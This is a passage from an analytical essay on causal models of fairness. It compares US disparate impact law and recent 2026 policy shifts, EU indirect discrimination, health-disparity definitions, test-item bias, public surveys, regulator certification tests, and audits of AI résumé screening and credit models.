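The third step compares the company's rule with one the company doesn't use. The labels have no counterpart to this step, because they only mark whether influence through the existing test is acceptable. Suppose again that one section of the test depends on local idioms, adds 2 points to the gap and predicts nothing. A worker could argue that a test without that section would serve the company equally well.

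A causal graph also doesn't show intent. If the company deliberately gives points for local birth, a court would probably call that disparate treatment. If its model has learned to reward certain surnames and nobody has noticed, the influence may be just as large, but the worker would have to bring a disparate impact case.

The law also restricts the remedy. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The hiring company had to deduct 4 points from locally born applicants to remove exactly the forbidden influence through the job test. If a court treated local birth as national origin, that correction could be illegal. The company would then have to use a less exact remedy, such as rewriting the test.

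Discarding a test to avoid disparate impact can itself be illegal if people have already taken it. New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case, so discarding the results was disparate treatment.

### A new default in 2026

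Guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job.

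This resembles the choice between the two viewpoints that Kilbertus and colleagues describe. The guidelines are sceptical, since influence through a criterion is unacceptable until somebody justifies it. The opinion is close to the benevolent view. If nobody had any evidence about the employment record or the job test, an analyst following the guidelines would object to all 10 points, while one following the opinion, with the same data, might object only to the 1 point that background adds directly.

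The opinion also requires proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices. This requirement is reasonable when an employer uses several criteria and a worker blames all of them. It is harder to apply to A → X → R → Y. The 3 points on that path exist because earlier employers discriminated and because this company uses the test. They would disappear if either were absent, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause.

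Other parts of the government have moved in the same direction. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). That December, the Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Education Department has done the same in its rules for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission now argues that disparate impact cases exceed its authority, Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

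Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. In July 2026 the agency also voted to propose ending the yearly reports on employees' sex and race that larger companies have filed since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) quotes the agency's chair as saying that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Critics say that the agency will lose a means of finding discrimination. The first step of a case requires a gap between groups, which is harder to notice without these figures.

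The opinion leaves Title VII unchanged, and workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. An employer that relies on the looser standard may therefore lose in court. Former leaders of the EEOC call the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

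Much depends on whether employers may consider criminal records by default. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that the agency voted in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with a criminal history. Forbidding the path from race to hiring through criminal records can do harm too. The economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers before and after New Jersey and New York City banned questions about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer see the record apparently guessed it from race, so in a causal graph, blocking the path through the record strengthened the path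 through perceived race.

In *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Balingit (2026) describes a lawsuit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective schools in order to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy was intended to discriminate.

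Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and received 45% of places under an old policy but 32% under a new one. Its share of places still exceeds its share of applicants, but it fell by 13 percentage points. A causal graph of the new policy would show neither the loss nor the reason for the change, since both depend on comparing the two policies. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect employment law.

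### Objective justification in Europe

European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule discriminates if it would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none.

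The same test applies to sex. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule requiring police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court accepted that keeping the police effective was a legitimate aim, but noted that some police duties require little physical force and that height is not the same as fitness. Greece could have tested candidates' physical ability directly. The court left the final decision to the Greek courts, but said the rule did not seem justified.

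| Doctrine | Claimant must show | Employer must show |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact, under the statute | The practice causes a disparity and, if the employer then justifies it, the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Job-relatedness and business necessity |
| US disparate impact, according to the Office of Legal Counsel | The same, with stricter proof of cause and of the alternative | A rational link to a valid business purpose |
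| EU indirect discrimination | Facts that suggest a particular disadvantage | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

The main difference is that an American worker must find a better practice, while a European employer must explain why the existing one is necessary. The height rule might well pass the American opinion's test of being rational or convenient.

Necessity is also a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label cannot express. In the earlier example of jobs that involve lifting 25 kilograms, a European employer could probably defend setting a pass mark for strength but not ranking applicants by it. Sex affects hiring through strength under both rules, so labelling that path as acceptable would permit both.

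### Allowable differences in health research

Researchers who study health disparities have to decide which differences in care count as disparities. Building on a report by the US Institute of Medicine, Thomas McGuire and colleagues defined a disparity in 2006 as a difference in care that patients' health or preferences do not justify. They therefore treat health status, but not income, as an allowable reason for differences in care.

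Suppose that 40% of white patients and 38% of Black patients with a heart condition see a specialist, but the Black patients are sicker. If their health were the same as the white patients', only 30% of them would see one. The disparity after adjusting for health is therefore 10 percentage points, although the raw gap is 2. If adjusting for income as well reduced the disparity to 4 points, a researcher who reported only that figure would be treating poverty as a good reason for giving someone less care.

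Allowable variables resemble resolving variables, but the category is broader. Age can be allowable even though race doesn't influence it, so a researcher can adjust for age without settling whether it is a base variable, a confounder or a mediator. John Jackson's 2021 framework has one list of allowable variables for the health outcome and another for the factor that an intervention would equalise. For example, a patient's other illnesses might justify differences in treatment but not differences in mortality.

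Researchers can also study a single path in medicine. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to give readings that are too high for patients with dark skin, so doctors may miss a dangerous shortage of oxygen. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much this affects the use of ventilators in two large sets of intensive care records. With M for the patient's other measurements in hospital and V for the oxygen readings, they compared

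$$E[Y(1, M(1), V(1, M(1)))] - E[Y(1, M(1), V(0, M(1)))]$$

Here 1 means Black and 0 means white. The second term describes Black patients whose oxygen readings are what they would be for white patients with the same other measurements. The two terms barely differed in how many patients received a ventilator. The effect on how long patients stayed on the ventilator was larger and varied in size between the datasets.

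Hardly anyone would defend a path that runs through a faulty device, but V contains the true oxygen level as well as the reading and the error. If true levels differ between groups for reasons the other measurements don't capture, the estimate includes an allowable difference in medical need.

### Ability in educational testing

Test designers have examined the fairness of individual questions since the 1960s. They look for differential item functioning, where people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, describes this practice causally. Ability is a "resolving mediator", so the path from group through ability to the answer is permitted, and only the direct path from group to answer is unfair.

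For example, a question on the building regulations might contain a local idiom, so that among applicants who know the regulations equally well, 80% of those born locally answer it correctly and 60% of the others do. That 20-point difference is bias in the question. If locally born applicants also know the regulations better on average, the overall gap in correct answers will be larger than 20 points, but test designers accept the part that comes from the difference in knowledge.

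Nobody observes ability directly, so test designers usually match people by their total score. This matching finds questions that are unusually hard for one group. It fails if every question contains the same sort of idiom, because the bias then lowers that group's total scores too, and people with equal totals no longer have equal ability. According to the profession's standards, which Suk quotes, it is often unclear whether groups differ in ability or the test is biased.

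Treating ability as a resolving variable when writing test questions doesn't make it one for hiring. A question passes if it measures what the test is supposed to measure, even if an underfunded school has lowered its pupils' ability. Whether a college or employer should act on that ability is a separate decision, and Suk says that the intended use of a test has to justify the permitted paths.

### What the public accepts

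Surveys offer another way to choose labels. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 people whether it was fair for a court to use various facts about defendants to predict reoffending. They also asked about eight properties of each fact, such as whether it was relevant and reliable, whether people chose it, whether it invaded privacy, and whether belonging to a sensitive group caused it. The researchers could use a person's answers about these properties to predict, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would call the use of the fact fair.

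Several of these properties correspond to arguments from ethics, including choice, relevance and consequences, but only one corresponds to an arrow from the sensitive attribute. People disagreed considerably about which facts were fair to use, yet one model could predict most of their judgements from the eight properties. They therefore seem to disagree more about which properties a fact has than about what makes it unfair. Some of those properties can be checked against evidence. For example, two people who disagree about whether unemployment is voluntary might agree about the label if they learned why defendants had lost their jobs.

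Later experiments suggest that opinions about using race directly aren't fixed either. In 2020, Galen Harrison and colleagues showed 502 online workers pairs of bail models, each with one desirable property but not another. In some pairs, one model ignored race and the other equalised some other quantity. No preference was overwhelming, and a substantial minority strongly preferred each side of every trade-off.

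Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers found in 2021 that most people disliked the use of race or gender in predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Support rose substantially after people read a short passage explaining that ignoring race could lead to more Black defendants being detained, and that ignoring gender could lead to more women being detained. The passage had a similar effect on computer scientists and lawyers. Many people who appear to object to the direct path in principle may therefore be objecting to the effects they expect it to have.

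A 2022 follow-up by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions also influence which facts people consider fair. The labels produced by a vote would therefore depend on who took part. All four studies concern American criminal justice, and their participants judged single facts or whole models. Someone who accepts the use of education may not have considered that race could affect it through school funding, and might answer differently if asked about that path.

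### A regulator's test for allowed variables

Someone in authority may have to choose the labels despite such disagreements. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator that certifies a bank's lending software. The regulator decides which variables are sensitive and treats all their causes as sensitive too. The bank discloses every input and how it computes each one. The bank can then ask the regulator to allow certain variables, such as salary, even though they are associated with gender.

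To get a variable allowed, the bank must argue business necessity and support it with data. It might show, for example, that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. Chockler and Halpern admit that people dispute which reasons are good enough. In an example they borrow, a state government prefers applicants from prestigious universities because these applicants have done best in the past, and this preference excludes many African Americans. They think the government would need a strong case for using university rank.

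All other inputs must pass two tests. They must reveal almost nothing about a sensitive variable on their own, and nothing beyond what the allowed variables already reveal. For a sensitive variable A, some values d of the disallowed inputs and some values v of the allowed ones, the tests are

$$\frac{|P(A=a) - P(A=a \mid D=d)|}{sd(A)} < \varepsilon$$

$$\frac{|P(A=a \mid V=v) - P(A=a \mid D=d, V=v)|}{sd(A)} < \varepsilon$$

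The regulator chooses the threshold ε. Suppose half the applicants are women, so the standard deviation of gender, coded as 0 or 1, is 0.5. If 60% of the applicants who read a certain magazine are women, their share is 0.1 higher than among all applicants. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the magazine fails at a threshold of 0.1.

The second test is necessary because inputs can reveal more together than separately. Suppose half of men and half of women earn high salaries, and half of each own a pet. Among men, the pet owners are exactly the high earners, while among women, pet ownership and salary are unrelated. Pet ownership alone gives no information about gender, but a high earner without a pet must be a woman.

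Together, these rules nearly require every input to be either a resolving variable or a base variable. They are stricter about base variables than counterfactual fairness is, because an input such as age does not qualify if it is merely associated with the attribute. The bank would have to argue for age as an allowed variable, even if nobody thinks gender influences it.

Finally, the regulator changes each applicant's sensitive variables while holding the allowed ones fixed, and checks that the decision stays the same. It must stay the same for every applicant, not just on average. Checking every conceivable applicant could take impossibly long, but checking the actual applicants is quick if there are few sensitive variables.

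Surprisingly, allowing a variable can make a fair system unfair. Suppose women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan. If salary becomes an allowed variable, the regulator holds a woman's salary at "low" and changes her gender. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the bank refuses the loan. A bank that asks for more allowed variables may therefore fail a test it would otherwise pass.

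The procedure can show whether the software uses its declared inputs as declared. In one example, a bank hides gender in the last digit of the salary, and a regulator who knows how the bank computes its inputs should catch this. The procedure doesn't determine which variables should be allowed, but it makes that decision visible, so someone who objects to a certified system knows what to challenge.

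### Job-relevant and redlining effects in résumé screening

*PopResume* classifies education and work experience in advance as business necessity, and name and home state as redlining, a term for using location or similar signals to exclude a group. The researchers generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and had eight AI systems score samples of them from 0 to 100. The combinations of occupation, résumé format, attribute and model gave 120 cases.

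| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Both kinds of mediator carry influence | 53 of 120 |
| Only qualifications carry influence | 6 of 120 |
| Only names and addresses carry influence | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 |

Adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The patterns with 6 cases are weak evidence on their own, because with 95% confidence intervals, about 6 in 120 tests of any single effect would show one even if none existed.

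The first row is also puzzling, because a system that reads only a résumé can respond to gender only through what the résumé contains. If the analysis includes everything relevant, the direct effect ought to be zero. The researchers suggest that the models infer gender from names or education, but an effect through names should count as redlining, not as a direct effect. The way the analysis sorts variables with many values into broad groups may partly explain the result. If two names fall into the same group and a model treats them differently, the difference appears as a direct effect. An auditor would object to both effects, so confusing them matters less than confusing either with the effect of qualifications.

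Since the two kinds of mediator may influence each other, *PopResume* calculates each effect in both possible orders and takes the average. Suppose a model gives 10 extra points only to people who have both a typically male name and long experience. Whichever changes second is credited with all 10 points, so each receives 5 on average. The method would then classify half the effect as job-relevant and half as redlining. This equal split is a convention, so an employer could hardly use it to prove that 5 of the points are lawful.

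The labels are also open to question. A résumé audit that treats education as a business necessity assumes what the employer in Griggs, which required a high-school education, failed to prove. The researchers acknowledge that other classifications are possible. Their method can show that a system's scores depend on names, which is useful whatever one thinks of education, but it can't show that the influence of education is justified.

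### What a path is worth to the decision-maker

Business necessity would be easier to judge if employers had to say how much accuracy they would lose by dropping a criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim's measure of the extra prediction error from blocking a path gives such a figure. They also show that the total loss from blocking every path is the sum of the losses from blocking the paths one after another.

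The order can matter a great deal. Suppose the hiring score exactly equals expected performance and half the applicants are locally born. If the company must leave out k points of the influence of background, its best option is to give everyone the average, k/2. Each prediction is then off by k/2, which adds k²/4 to the mean squared error. The table shows the cost of removing the 1 direct point and the 9 indirect ones in either order:

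| Order | Cost of the direct path | Cost of the indirect paths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path first | 0.25 | 24.75 | 25 |
| Indirect paths first | 4.75 | 20.25 | 25 |

Removing the direct path second increases the loss 19 times as much as removing it first. An employer defending the path could report the larger figure, and a critic could report the smaller one. Averaging over the orders gives 2.5, which at least prevents either side from choosing the order that suits it.

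A court could reject an employer's claim that a criterion is indispensable if dropping the criterion barely reduces predictive accuracy. In that case the claim is false, and the worker may have found the equally effective alternative that US law requires. A large drop in accuracy is less conclusive, because it shows only that the criterion predicts the recorded outcome, which may itself be biased.

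### Committing to labels and recording them

An institution that chooses its labels after seeing the results can choose the ones that excuse it. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that the institution publish a causal graph with permitted and forbidden paths before using a model. The signed record of each decision would then include a digital fingerprint of the graph, so the institution couldn't later replace the graph without being noticed.

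One test of the idea used 10,000 artificial credit applicants. Two experts independently labelled the arrows in the causal graph. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They used official guidance to settle their disagreements. They agreed almost as well about values as about facts, which is mildly encouraging, but two people labelling a small graph provide little evidence of how well a bank and its critics would agree.

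The audit measures how many applicants would get a different decision if their gender changed along the forbidden paths only. When the researchers built in direct discrimination and used the correct graph, the figure was 43%. When they left the direct arrow out of the graph, it fell to 1.2%, well below their limit of 5%. An institution could therefore publish a graph without the direct arrow, keep perfect records and pass the audit. Committing to a graph in advance prevents the institution from changing it later but doesn't ensure that the graph is correct.

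The test of proxy discrimination is less convincing. It penalises applicants over 55, and reportedly 38.6% of decisions would change if the applicant's gender were changed. But age is independent of gender in the published equations, so changing an applicant's gender shouldn't affect that penalty.

Zanna and colleagues propose Causal Cards, which are meant to keep such weaknesses on record alongside an audit's conclusion. A card has six fields: the claim and its context, the causal graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions, how far the finding changes under alternatives, the status of the claim ("stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved"), and what the institution will do.

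The labels "stable" and "assumption-sensitive" apply to individual claims, not to a whole graph. In the hiring example, the claim that local birth raises the score is stable because it holds whether or not landlords discriminate. The claim that 5 points are unfair is assumption-sensitive because the figure depends on which variable is resolving, what landlords do and how strongly hidden motivation affects the score.

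A card like this shows a manager how far the verdict depends on the labels, and it includes a warning against reading a failure to find discrimination as proof of fairness. It doesn't set a limit on acceptable uncertainty. Zanna and colleagues haven't tested whether people who receive such cards use them well, and a busy manager might read only the status.

The cards also have no field for who chose the labels or on what authority, although Zanna and colleagues want lawyers, outside experts and affected people to be able to contribute. Adding one would be simple. Suppose one employer permits the path through criminal records because a study of its own staff found that such records predict theft, and another permits it because a government opinion presumes that background checks are related to the job. Their cards could list the same permitted path without showing that only the first employer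 has evidence for it.
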